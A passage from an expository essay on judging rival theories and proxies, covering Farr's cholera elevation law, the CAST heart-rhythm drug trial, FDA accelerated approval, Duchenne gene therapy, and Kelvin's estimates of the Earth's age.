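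Farr now concluded that contact, air and sewer vapour together accounted for at most five deaths per 10,000 across London, and that water had determined the character of the epidemic. Changes in biology made this easier to accept. Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation had replaced much of the chemistry behind cholerine, and over the next few years Farr came to describe the causes of epidemic diseases almost as living organisms. But he never gave up the elevation law. He included modified versions of it in his reports on both later epidemics because he couldn't believe that such a regular pattern was a coincidence. In a sense he was right, since a district's elevation was related to how contaminated its water was.

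### Evidence that could have ranked the theories at the time

Farr's theory did better on close fit, successful prediction, confirmation in another city and agreement with accepted medicine. But if height and dirty water go together in every data set, more data of the same kind will only lead to the same mistake. The useful cases are those where the water changed but the height didn't.

Some of these were in Farr's 1852 report. Exeter moved its water intake upstream of the town after the 1832 epidemic, and its cholera deaths fell from 347 in 1832 to 44 in 1849. Hull switched from spring water to a river that carried its own sewage, and its deaths rose from about 300 to 1,178 over the same period. Much else could have changed in those 17 years, but each town's elevation stayed the same.

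South London provided a better comparison. Between 1849 and 1854, cholera deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the sub-districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied. In the mixed area they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. In one part of Lambeth, full of skinyards and factories that people often blamed for cholera, deaths fell from 215 to 49. Parkes thought the Lambeth Company's change of source was better evidence than Snow's house-to-house figures, and this evidence didn't depend on the house counts he found inadequate.

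Farr stated the principle in 1853, before the best results were available and while he still favoured foul air, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. Anyone applying it in early 1855 would have ranked water above height as a cause of cholera deaths. But the principle wouldn't have shown that people had to swallow the water. The best evidence for that came from the Hampstead widow and her niece, who fell ill far from Soho's air, and a doctor could reasonably have hesitated to base a theory of disease on two deaths.

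Other rules that seem to follow from Snow's success do worse. A doctor who trusted bold arguments from symptoms and analogy would have accepted Snow on cholera, but might also have accepted him on plague and yellow fever. William Budd, a Bristol doctor who reasoned in much the same way, published a similar theory 29 days after Snow's first pamphlet and announced that the cause was a fungus. Microscopists soon showed that the supposed fungus was something else. Budd was still closer to the truth than Farr was at the time, because he was looking for a living thing that people swallowed in water, but his evidence for it was worthless.

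## Medicine: heart-rhythm drugs judged by a substitute measure

Cholera killed within days, so Farr and Snow could count deaths. Doctors who test a treatment for heart disease or cancer may wait years for enough deaths to compare, so they often measure something that changes sooner. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, such as a laboratory value or tumour size, that stands in for survival or health in a trial. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, contrast it with a clinical endpoint, which directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives.

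Berger (2004) explains in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that researchers usually use a substitute measure because trials of survival can take too long and need too many patients. If a heart drug cuts deaths from 4% to 3%, the standard formula shows that a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same drug raises the share of patients with a steady heart rhythm from 20% to 80%, about a dozen patients in each group are enough.

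### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. Abnormal ventricular rhythms predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so they didn't seem to be merely a sign of a weak heart. It was also plausible that the extra beats caused deaths, because one at the wrong moment can set off a fatal rhythm. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

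Doctors therefore ranked treating the beats above leaving them alone. Several trials in the 1970s and 1980s tested whether suppressing the beats helped patients, but according to Wiki Journal Club they were too small to settle the question. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to answer it by counting deaths.

### The trial

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres and planned to include 4,400. Patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that their heart's pumping function also had to be below a set level.

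Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and the investigators kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required reduction at 80–90%. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. This gave the theory a very favourable test, because the drugs had already worked on the surrogate in every participant. Both groups consisted of responders, so the comparison was fair even if patients whose rhythm responds to a drug have healthier hearts than those whose rhythm doesn't.

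In April 1989 the organisers stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months and breaks them down by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
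| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Deaths from abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 2.6 times as common as on placebo. The early results had put that ratio at 3.6. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the early results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death before treatment.

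Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and some deaths are normal after heart attacks. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances wouldn't have warned doctors either, because they were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. Each patient's heart tracing would also have made the treatment look successful.

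The investigators could not explain the extra deaths, and they continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official record, they stopped this part early too, in August 1991, again because of extra deaths.

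CAST reversed the experts' ranking only for the drugs and patients it tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with thickened hearts or stable coronary disease whom the trial had never studied. Some of those patients then took other rhythm drugs with serious side effects. The reviewers may be right that the ban is too broad, but the lack of testing in these patients doesn't show that flecainide is safe for them.

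### Prentice's criteria

In April 1989, the month in which CAST stopped the two drugs, a statistician published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient receives, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Then a valid surrogate satisfies

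$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(T \mid Z) = P(T).$$

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Statisticians usually check this through four conditions:

1. $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
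4. $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last condition is the demanding one. If it holds, then

$$P(T \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T \mid S = s)\, P(S = s \mid Z),$$

so a treatment can affect survival only by moving patients from one surrogate value to another, and anyone who knows how many patients it moved can calculate how many lives it saved.

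Suppose that half of 1,000 untreated heart patients have frequent extra beats and half have few. Within a year, 10% of those with frequent extra beats die, compared with 2% of the others. In a similar group of 1,000 patients, a drug reduces the number with frequent extra beats to 100. The table gives the deaths in the untreated group and in three versions of the treated group.

| | Deaths among patients with few beats | Deaths among patients with frequent beats | All deaths |
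|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10 of 500 (2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 60 |
| The beats cause the extra deaths, and the drug does nothing else | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 |
| The beats are only a sign of damaged muscle | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 |
| The beats cause the extra deaths, but the drug adds 5 percentage points of risk | 63 of 900 (7%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 78 |

If the beats are only a sign of damage, the 400 patients whose beats the drug suppressed have better heart tracings, but their hearts are still damaged and they still die at a rate of 10%. If suppressing the beats does prevent deaths but the drug harms the heart in some other way, it can prevent 32 deaths, cause 50 others and leave patients worse off overall. In both cases frequent beats still predict death among treated patients, but Prentice's fourth condition fails because patients with few beats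 die more often if they are taking the drug.

Doctors can't tell the three versions apart by studying untreated patients, however many they study, because those patients are the same in all three. A proxy's correlation with a goal before anyone acts on the proxy doesn't show that acting on it serves the goal. Farr's elevation law was a correlation of this sort, and the same caution applies to the proxies developers use as rewards for AI models.

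To optimise a measure safely, people need to know that changing it changes the outcome, and that their way of changing it doesn't do greater harm in another way. The second requirement is harder to meet with strong treatments. A drug that reliably suppresses extra beats alters the heart's electrical behaviour in general, so choosing the drugs that suppress them best may also mean choosing drugs that can disturb the rhythm more in other ways.

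Applying Prentice's criteria would have revealed the problem in CAST, but only by using the death counts that surrogates are supposed to make unnecessary. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify, and that they match Prentice's definition of a surrogate exactly only if both endpoints have just two possible values. A trial also cannot prove that a treatment has no effect at all beyond its effect on the surrogate. If a surrogate meets the criteria for one drug, it is reliable for other drugs only if they affect the disease through the same pathway.

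### Cholesterol as a better surrogate

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol has been a much more reliable substitute measure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite it as a validated surrogate, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as grounds for full approval because lowering it reliably reduces heart attacks and similar events.

LDL cholesterol is very probably a cause of heart attacks, because several different ways of lowering it also reduce heart attacks. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks its absorption from the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, help the liver clear LDL from the blood. All three lowered LDL and reduced heart attacks in large trials. People born with genes that keep their LDL low also have fewer heart attacks. It would be a strange coincidence if each of these protected the heart for a separate reason.

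Even so, a drug can lower LDL without helping patients. Torcetrapib reduced LDL by about a quarter and raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, but its makers abandoned it in 2006 after more patients died on it than in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which an LDL test does not measure.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA also accepts surrogates with much weaker support than LDL has. It created *accelerated approval* in 1992, during the HIV epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for conventional trials. A drug for a serious condition can qualify if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. Its maker must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a full one if the trial confirms the benefit, and can withdraw it otherwise.

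Congress tightened the rules in 2022, after a dispute over aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug. Three FDA advisers had resigned after the agency approved it despite doubtful evidence of benefit. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and can withdraw a failed drug faster. Drugmakers must report progress on their confirmatory trials every 180 days.

FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals up to 30 June 2025. In cancer, which accounts for most of them, the FDA granted eight for new uses in 2025 and converted 12 earlier ones. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by an advocacy group that supports the pathway, used public data to sort 344 approvals from June 1992 to December 2024 by what had become of them:

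| Status | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 189 | 55% |
| Withdrawn | 45 | 13% |
| Still awaiting a decision | 110 | 32% |

Of the 234 approvals with a final decision, 81% were converted to full approval. This suggests that the FDA's judgments about surrogates are far better than guesses, although the undecided drugs may do worse. Withdrawal doesn't always mean that a drug failed. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that 8% of all accelerated approvals were withdrawn for lack of clinical benefit, 3% because nobody ran the confirmatory trial, and 2% because of safety concerns.

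Conversion is an imperfect measure of success. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had been shown to extend patients' lives or improve their quality of life. The FDA may accept a confirmatory trial that uses another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour starts growing again.

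Whether a drug is shown to extend survival can depend on the setting. Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) had accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The drug remains approved in combination with another for patients whose cancer is under control after initial treatment, because it did extend survival in that setting.

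These corrections depend on somebody finishing the trial. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA requires after approval, for devices as well as drugs, were still late or overdue. Many other approvals never had this safeguard. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals, most of which were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate.

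Waiting for survival data can also harm patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Some of those patients would have died before a conventional trial ended.

### The dispute over Duchenne gene therapy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly affecting boys, in which muscles waste away because they lack a protein called dystrophin. The gene for dystrophin is too large for the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, so companies use a shortened gene that makes a smaller protein, microdystrophin. In 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to one such treatment, Elevidys, which was priced at $3.2 million per patient. The dispute is over whether finding microdystrophin in a boy's muscle is good enough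 evidence that the treatment will help him.

Supporters can point out that missing dystrophin causes the disease, so its replacement is a more promising surrogate than a sign of damage. Large trials are difficult because the disease is rare, and a boy who loses the ability to walk during a long trial is unlikely to regain it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that patients and manufacturers see restrictions on such drugs as unfair barriers to treatments that might bring substantial benefits. Elevidys also gained full approval a year after its accelerated approval, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*.

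Critics reply that microdystrophin isn't the natural protein, and that nobody knows how well the shortened version can do the natural one's job. Elevidys won full approval even though its main trial showed no significant improvement in the boys' overall motor scores, only in some secondary measures. Pfizer's rival therapy also produced a shortened dystrophin, and its main trial failed in 2024. Several deaths after treatment with Elevidys have also raised doubts about its safety, which a protein test on muscle can't address. By September 2026 the FDA was demanding proof that microdystrophin predicts clinical benefit. Lee (2026) defended this demand in an opinion column, *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*.

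The critics have the stronger argument about the surrogate, since two therapies raised the protein without clearly improving movement in their main trials. The supporters' point about lost time is a reason to accept more uncertainty, and families may reasonably accept more than a regulator would. But early approval can prolong the uncertainty, because parents who can get the drug outside a trial have less reason to enter their son in one where he might receive a placebo.

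## Historical science: Kelvin's age of the Earth

Nobody can rerun the formation of the Earth, so scientists have to estimate when it happened from what they can measure now. In 1862 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the warmth of underground rock to calculate that the Earth had solidified 98 million years ago. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Over the next 35 years Kelvin revised his estimate using better data, but the revisions moved it further from the true age.

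### Dating the Earth by its heat

Rock gets warmer with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. Kelvin reasoned that the planet had once been much hotter, and that he could work out how long it had been cooling from how quickly the temperature rises with depth near the surface.

In American Scientist (2007), the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare this to finding a roast turkey in a freezer. After five minutes, only the outer centimetre has cooled, and the temperature rises by 20°C for each millimetre below the skin. After 20 minutes, the outer two centimetres have cooled, and the rise is 10°C per millimetre. A turkey with a rise of 5°C per millimetre has been in the freezer for 80 minutes.

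Kelvin's 1862 paper, *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, applies the same reasoning to the planet.

1. The Earth starts as solid rock, all at the temperature at which it froze. Kelvin took this to be 7,000°F, or about 3,900°C.
2. The surface cools at once and stays cool.
3. Heat from below reaches the surface only by conduction. Joseph Fourier had worked out the mathematics of this, in which the time heat needs to travel a given distance grows with the square of the distance.
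4. The cold outer layer therefore thickens more and more slowly, and the temperature gradient at the surface becomes gentler.

If $T$ is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, $\kappa$ is the rate at which heat spreads through rock and $t$ is the time since cooling began, the gradient $G$ at the surface is

$$G = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa t}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{T^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}.$$

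Kelvin took $G$ to be 1°F for every 50 feet, or about 36°C per kilometre. Measurements on rocks near Edinburgh gave him a $\kappa$ of about 400 square feet a year. $T/G$ is then 350,000 feet, and $t$ is $350{,}000^2/(400\pi)$, or just under 98 million years.

Kelvin admitted that he was "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures. Measurements of how quickly the ground warms with depth also varied, from 1°F in 15 feet to 1°F in 110 feet. He therefore gave wide limits for the Earth's age, from 20 to 400 million years. American Scientist gives his lower limit as 24 million.

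The limits narrowed after experimenters measured the temperature at which rock melts. In the early 1890s Carl Barus found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, is thoroughly liquid at 1,200°C. The calculated age depends on the square of the starting temperature, so replacing 3,900°C with 1,200°C cuts it to a little under 10 million years. The American geologist Clarence King allowed for the effect of pressure, which raises the melting point deeper down, and arrived at 24 million. Kelvin settled on 20 to 40 million years, "probably much nearer 20 than 40", in his 1897 address *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*.

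### The Sun seems to agree

Kelvin also calculated the age of the Sun. The only plausible source for its energy at the time was gravity, because matter gives off heat as it falls together. Dividing the heat released in forming the Sun by the rate at which it shines gives the longest time it could have been shining. For a Sun of mass $M$, radius $R$, uniform density and power output $L$, modern values give

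$$\frac{3}{5}\,\frac{GM^2}{R} \div L \approx 19 \text{ million years},$$

where $G$ is now the gravitational constant. The real Sun is denser towards the centre, which raises the figure. In *Popular Lectures and Addresses* Kelvin put the original supply at 10 million years' worth of heat at the present rate, with 50 or 100 million possible.

Kelvin's third argument relied on the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation. At the rate he and two colleagues estimated, the Earth would have been spinning twice as fast 7.2 billion years ago. A planet that solidified at that speed would have kept a large bulge, with dry land all round the equator standing 64.5 kilometres above the polar sea floor. The Earth has no such bulge, so he concluded that it was certainly not solid 5 billion years ago and probably still not solid 1 billion years ago.

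So three physical arguments pointed to a limited age, and two of them gave similar numbers. King compared his estimate of 24 million years for the Earth's age with estimates of 15 or 20 million years for the Sun's. He wrote that this "concordance" strengthened the physicists' case and put the burden of proof on geologists. Kelvin quoted the passage with approval in 1895 in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*.

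But the arguments were less independent than they seemed. The cooling and tidal arguments both assumed that the Earth's interior is too rigid to flow, and the cooling and solar arguments both assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy. The Earth and Sun figures agreed even though they were wrong for different reasons. The solar calculation failed because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and the cooling calculation failed because the Earth's interior can flow.

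This is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Both calculations divide a store of heat by the rate at which it escapes, so overlooking part of the store gives too young an age, and two such estimates are likely to err in the same direction. The original ranges were also so wide that many pairs of wrong answers would have seemed to agree.

### The geologists' unlimited time

Kelvin's opponents were geologists who followed James Hutton and Charles Lyell. They explained mountains and valleys by slow processes still at work, such as erosion, which needed an enormous amount of time. In 1867 Kelvin asked one of them, Andrew Ramsay, how much time the history of Scotland's landscape required. Ramsay could suggest no limit, and accepted a billion years and then ten billion. When Kelvin asked whether the Sun had been shining for a million million years, Ramsay answered that he was as incapable of understanding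 the physicists' reasons for limiting time as Kelvin was of understanding the geologists' reasons for not limiting it. Kelvin told Ramsay that he could understand the physicists' reasons perfectly if he gave his mind to it.

Ramsay's evidence was real, but nobody could derive a reliable age from it. Charles Darwin had estimated that the sea took 300 million years to wear away the Weald, a region of southern England. The geologist Joseph Jukes thought the true figure might be a hundred times smaller or a hundred times larger, which allows anything from 3 million to 30 billion years. John Phillips used the thickness of rock layers and concluded that life was between 38 and 96 million years old. These estimates depended on past rates of erosion and deposition, which were largely guesswork.

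Many geologists gradually yielded to Kelvin. In an 1895 article from *Nature* excerpted in *Geological Time*, Archibald Geikie wrote that they had been willing to accept Kelvin's 100 million years, but that the physicists kept remorselessly reducing the time they allowed. In the same year, the geologist William Sollas calculated from geological evidence that the Cambrian period had probably begun less than 17 million years ago. It began about 540 million years ago, so his estimate was too low by a factor of more than 30.

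Chamberlin, an American geologist, was among those who did not give in to Kelvin. When he replied to Kelvin's address in 1899, he thought most competent geologists were still closer to Hutton and Lyell than to their opponents. He also asked whether the Sun might contain unrecognised sources of heat. This was the right objection to the solar calculation, though nobody could support it with evidence until several years later.

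### Perry's thin lid

In 1894 John Perry, an engineering professor and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the fault in the cooling calculation. He accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumptions. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published in *Nature* in 1895.

In Kelvin's rigid Earth, the heat now reaching the surface comes from roughly the outer 100 kilometres, because heat from deeper down hasn't had time to arrive. Perry suggested that heat might move much more easily in the interior, for instance by convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks. Heat from the whole planet would then keep the surface warm, and the gradient could stay steep for billions of years. American Scientist replaces the turkey with a bottle of hot cider, in which churning keeps hot liquid against the thin glass wall.

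A simplified version of the argument, using Kelvin's own figures, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a solid lid of thickness $D$ covers an interior that is so well mixed that it has a single temperature $T$. The gradient in the lid is $T/D$. The heat stored in the Earth depends on its volume and the rate of loss depends on its surface area, so for a planet of radius $R$

$$T = T_0\, e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{R D}{3\kappa}.$$

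With a lid 50 kilometres thick, $\tau$ is about 2.9 billion years. The gradient starts at $3{,}900/50$, or 78°C per kilometre, and takes $\tau \ln(78/36)$, or about 2.2 billion years, to fall to the observed 36. According to American Scientist, Perry's model with this lid and modern values for the rock allows any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

The answer depends heavily on the thickness of the lid, which Perry had no way to measure. If the lid is 100 kilometres thick, the same calculation gives only about 400 million years. Perry therefore hadn't found the Earth's age, but he had shown that Kelvin was wrong to use the observed gradient to rule out billions of years.

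Kelvin had reasons for assuming that the Earth's interior was rigid. In experiments, molten rock shrank by about 20% as it froze, so an early crust would have broken up and sunk, and the planet would have filled with solid rock from the bottom. The tides also showed that the Earth is stiffer than a globe of glass. But tides pull on the rock for only hours at a time, and a material that resists a pull for hours may give way over millions of years. Kelvin knew of one such material, shoemaker's wax, and liked to show audiences a layer of it with corks beneath and bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but after a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk. Perry alluded to this wax when he argued that rock might also flow over a billion years.

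Kelvin's published reply challenged Perry's mathematics and his separate proposal that rock conducts heat better when it is hot, but didn't discuss a convecting interior. Kelvin cited experiments on five kinds of rock in which conductivity either hardly changed or fell as the rock got hotter. Perry himself corrected the mathematics in *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), which cut one of his multiples of Kelvin's age to less than a third of its earlier value. Kelvin was right on both points, but neither affects a convecting interior. Readers could easily miss this. *On the Age of the World* (1895), a geological article, concludes from the experiments that Perry's hypothesis about conductivity almost certainly had no support.

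### Why radioactivity was not the main error

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. The next year Ernest Rutherford lectured on this with Kelvin in the audience, and tactfully said that Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age had assumed nobody would discover a new source of heat. Many people still believe that radioactive heat explains Kelvin's mistake.

*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007), the paper behind the American Scientist article, argues that accounting for radioactive heat would have changed Kelvin's estimate only slightly. Radioactive elements now produce about half as much heat as the Earth loses. But in a rigid Earth, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres could reach the surface within 100 million years, and that layer has about 5% of the mantle's volume. If the elements were spread evenly, those in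 the layer would supply about 2.5% of the heat flowing out. Reducing the temperature gradient by 2.5% raises Kelvin's age by about 5%, from 98 to 103 million years. The elements are not spread evenly, but England and his colleagues report that a calculation using the actual distribution leads to the same conclusion.

Hofmeister and Criss (2007) published a one-page comment on their paper under the same title. Although adding radioactivity to Kelvin's rigid model would hardly have changed his answer, radioactivity matters a good deal to how the Earth has cooled if the interior convects, because convection can carry radioactive heat from the whole mantle to the surface.

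### Ranking the rivals

Ages that differ so much are best compared by ratio. The table shows how many times too low or too high each estimate is, taking the true age as 4.5 billion years.

| Estimate | Age in millions of years | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1862, main figure | 98 | 46 times too low |
| Kelvin, 1862, full range | 20 to 400 | 225 to 11 times too low |
| King, 1893 | 24 | 188 times too low |
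| Kelvin, 1897 | 20 to 40 | 225 to 113 times too low |
| Perry, 1895, upper limit with a 50 km lid | 2,000 to 3,000 | 2.3 to 1.5 times too low |
| Ramsay, 1867, the larger age he accepted | 10,000 | 2.2 times too high |

Ranking the estimates by subtraction would change the order and put Kelvin's 98 million years, which is 4.4 billion too short, ahead of Ramsay's 10 billion, which is 5.5 billion too long. It would also put an estimate of one week ahead of Ramsay's, because no underestimate can be off by more than the Earth's full age of 4.5 billion years.

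In 1862 Kelvin's upper limit for the Earth's age was 20 times his lower limit, and by 1897 it was only twice as large. His estimate had become ten times more precise, but its upper limit, the end closer to the truth, had gone from 11 times too low to 113 times too low. The limits covered his uncertainty about the formula's inputs, such as the melting point of rock, but not the possibility that the formula described the wrong kind of planet. More measurements of those inputs could not have helped, since Kelvin's method still gives only 24 to 96 million years with the best modern values, according to American Scientist.

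The rivals disagreed about more than magnitude. Kelvin was right that the Earth has a finite age and that physical laws limit it. Ramsay set no limit and didn't think he could judge the physics, but he was right that the Earth might be billions of years old. Perry was right on all three points, so he comes first on any reasonable count. The order of the other two depends on how we list the points, which makes this a real case of framework dependence. If we count the three points equally, Kelvin leads by two to one. If we split magnitude into "more than half a billion years", "more than a billion" and "more than two billion", Ramsay leads by three to two.

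Kelvin's use of physics is also a merit of his method rather than of his answer, and such a merit may prove useful later, as it did here. Geologists came to accept that the Earth's age was finite and that they should try to calculate it, and they now use his cooling formula to explain the depth of most of the ocean floor. A judge in 1867 could sensibly have chosen Kelvin's work as the more promising line of research, but would have done better with Ramsay on whether evolution had had enough time.

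### Radiometric dating

The evidence that settled the matter had nothing to do with how the Earth cools. Radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate, so a mineral that contains uranium slowly accumulates lead. If $P$ is the number of uranium atoms left, $D$ the number of lead atoms they have produced and $\lambda$ the decay rate, the mineral's age is

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{D}{P}\right).$$

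In 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood used this idea to estimate that various minerals were about 400 million to 2.2 billion years old. Methods improved, and in 1956 Clair Patterson used the lead in five meteorites to date the Earth at 4.55 billion years, plus or minus 70 million.

Uranium also provides a check that Kelvin's calculations lacked. It has two long-lived forms, which decay at different rates into different forms of lead. Suppose a crystal is 2.7 billion years old but has lost half of its lead. One form of uranium will give an age of about 1.5 billion years and the other about 2.1 billion, so the disagreement exposes the loss. When the two ages match, a geologist can be fairly confident that the crystal hasn't lost lead. The match between Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun was much weaker evidence, because the most likely mistakes would have made both ages too low.

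### Smoking guns and lost evidence

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013) that scientists settle questions like this by proposing several explanations for puzzling traces of the past, then looking for a further trace, the "smoking gun", that one explanation accounts for better than the others. She thinks they can reasonably expect to find one because most events have many effects. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, debris, lava and a crater, and a geologist can infer the eruption from only a small part of this.

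Her main example is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the suggested causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found a layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust. This left only volcanoes and a meteorite as serious candidates. Quartz grains with fractures known only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites then convinced most geologists that a meteorite had struck, and fossils later linked the impact to the extinction.

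The dispute over the Earth's age eventually fit this pattern, with lead as the smoking gun, but the evidence available earlier could not settle it. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, describes a rule that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. We would expect a temperature gradient of 36°C per kilometre from both a rigid Earth 98 million years old and a convecting one 2.2 billion years old. The lead was there all along, but nobody could use it to date the Earth before the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Cleland's argument makes it likely that a decisive trace exists, but that is little help to people who have to rank the theories before they know what to look for.

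Derek Turner is less optimistic that traces of the past survive. He accepts that the search for a smoking gun is one important method among several, but points out that geological processes often degrade or destroy the traces a hypothesis predicts. Cleland concedes some of this, noting that the crater from the meteorite linked to the dinosaurs' extinction could easily have vanished if it had formed in the ocean floor. The early Earth supports Turner, because the oldest known rocks are about 4 billion years old and none survives from the planet's formation, which is why Patterson used meteorites. The meteorites preserved evidence that Earth had lost, so the case also gives Cleland some support, though one success can't show how often lost evidence survives elsewhere.

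Meteorites can date the Earth only if the two formed at about the same time from the same material. Adrian Currie argues that such links between past events are an important source of evidence that both Cleland and her critics tend to overlook. His example in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* is the sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Their bones show that they grew too fast for cold-blooded animals. If they were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts, which their long necks and swallowing food unchewed would have made possible. Evidence that they were warm-blooded therefore supports the claim that they ate this much, and vice versa.

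Currie's approach explains Patterson's success well, but coherence alone would also have favoured Kelvin. A young Earth fitted a young Sun, and the link between them was sound because life on Earth needs sunlight. But neither age had reliable evidence of its own, so neither could support the other. Patterson could test his link between the Earth and meteorites by measuring the lead in modern ocean sediment, a rough sample of the Earth's crust. The lead matched the pattern he would expect if the Earth and the meteorites had the same age and the same original lead.

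## Agreement between experts: an Assyrian inscription and medical ratings

Geologists trust two matching uranium ages because a loss of lead would have made them differ. People who judge the same question can check one another similarly, but only if their likely mistakes would lead them to different answers. Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun agreed, but both were far too low. In 1857 a learned society in London used agreement between translators to test whether anyone could read Assyrian. In 1979 two statisticians worked out how to estimate doctors' error rates from the doctors' ratings alone.

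### Why people doubted the decipherment

Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia, is related to Hebrew and Arabic. Scribes wrote it in cuneiform, a script of wedge-shaped marks usually pressed into clay, and knowledge of the script died out about two thousand years ago. Modern scholars began to decipher it using inscriptions that Persian kings had carved in three languages. The most useful was on a cliff at Behistun in Iran. By the late 1840s scholars could read the Old Persian version, so they knew roughly what the Akkadian version meant.

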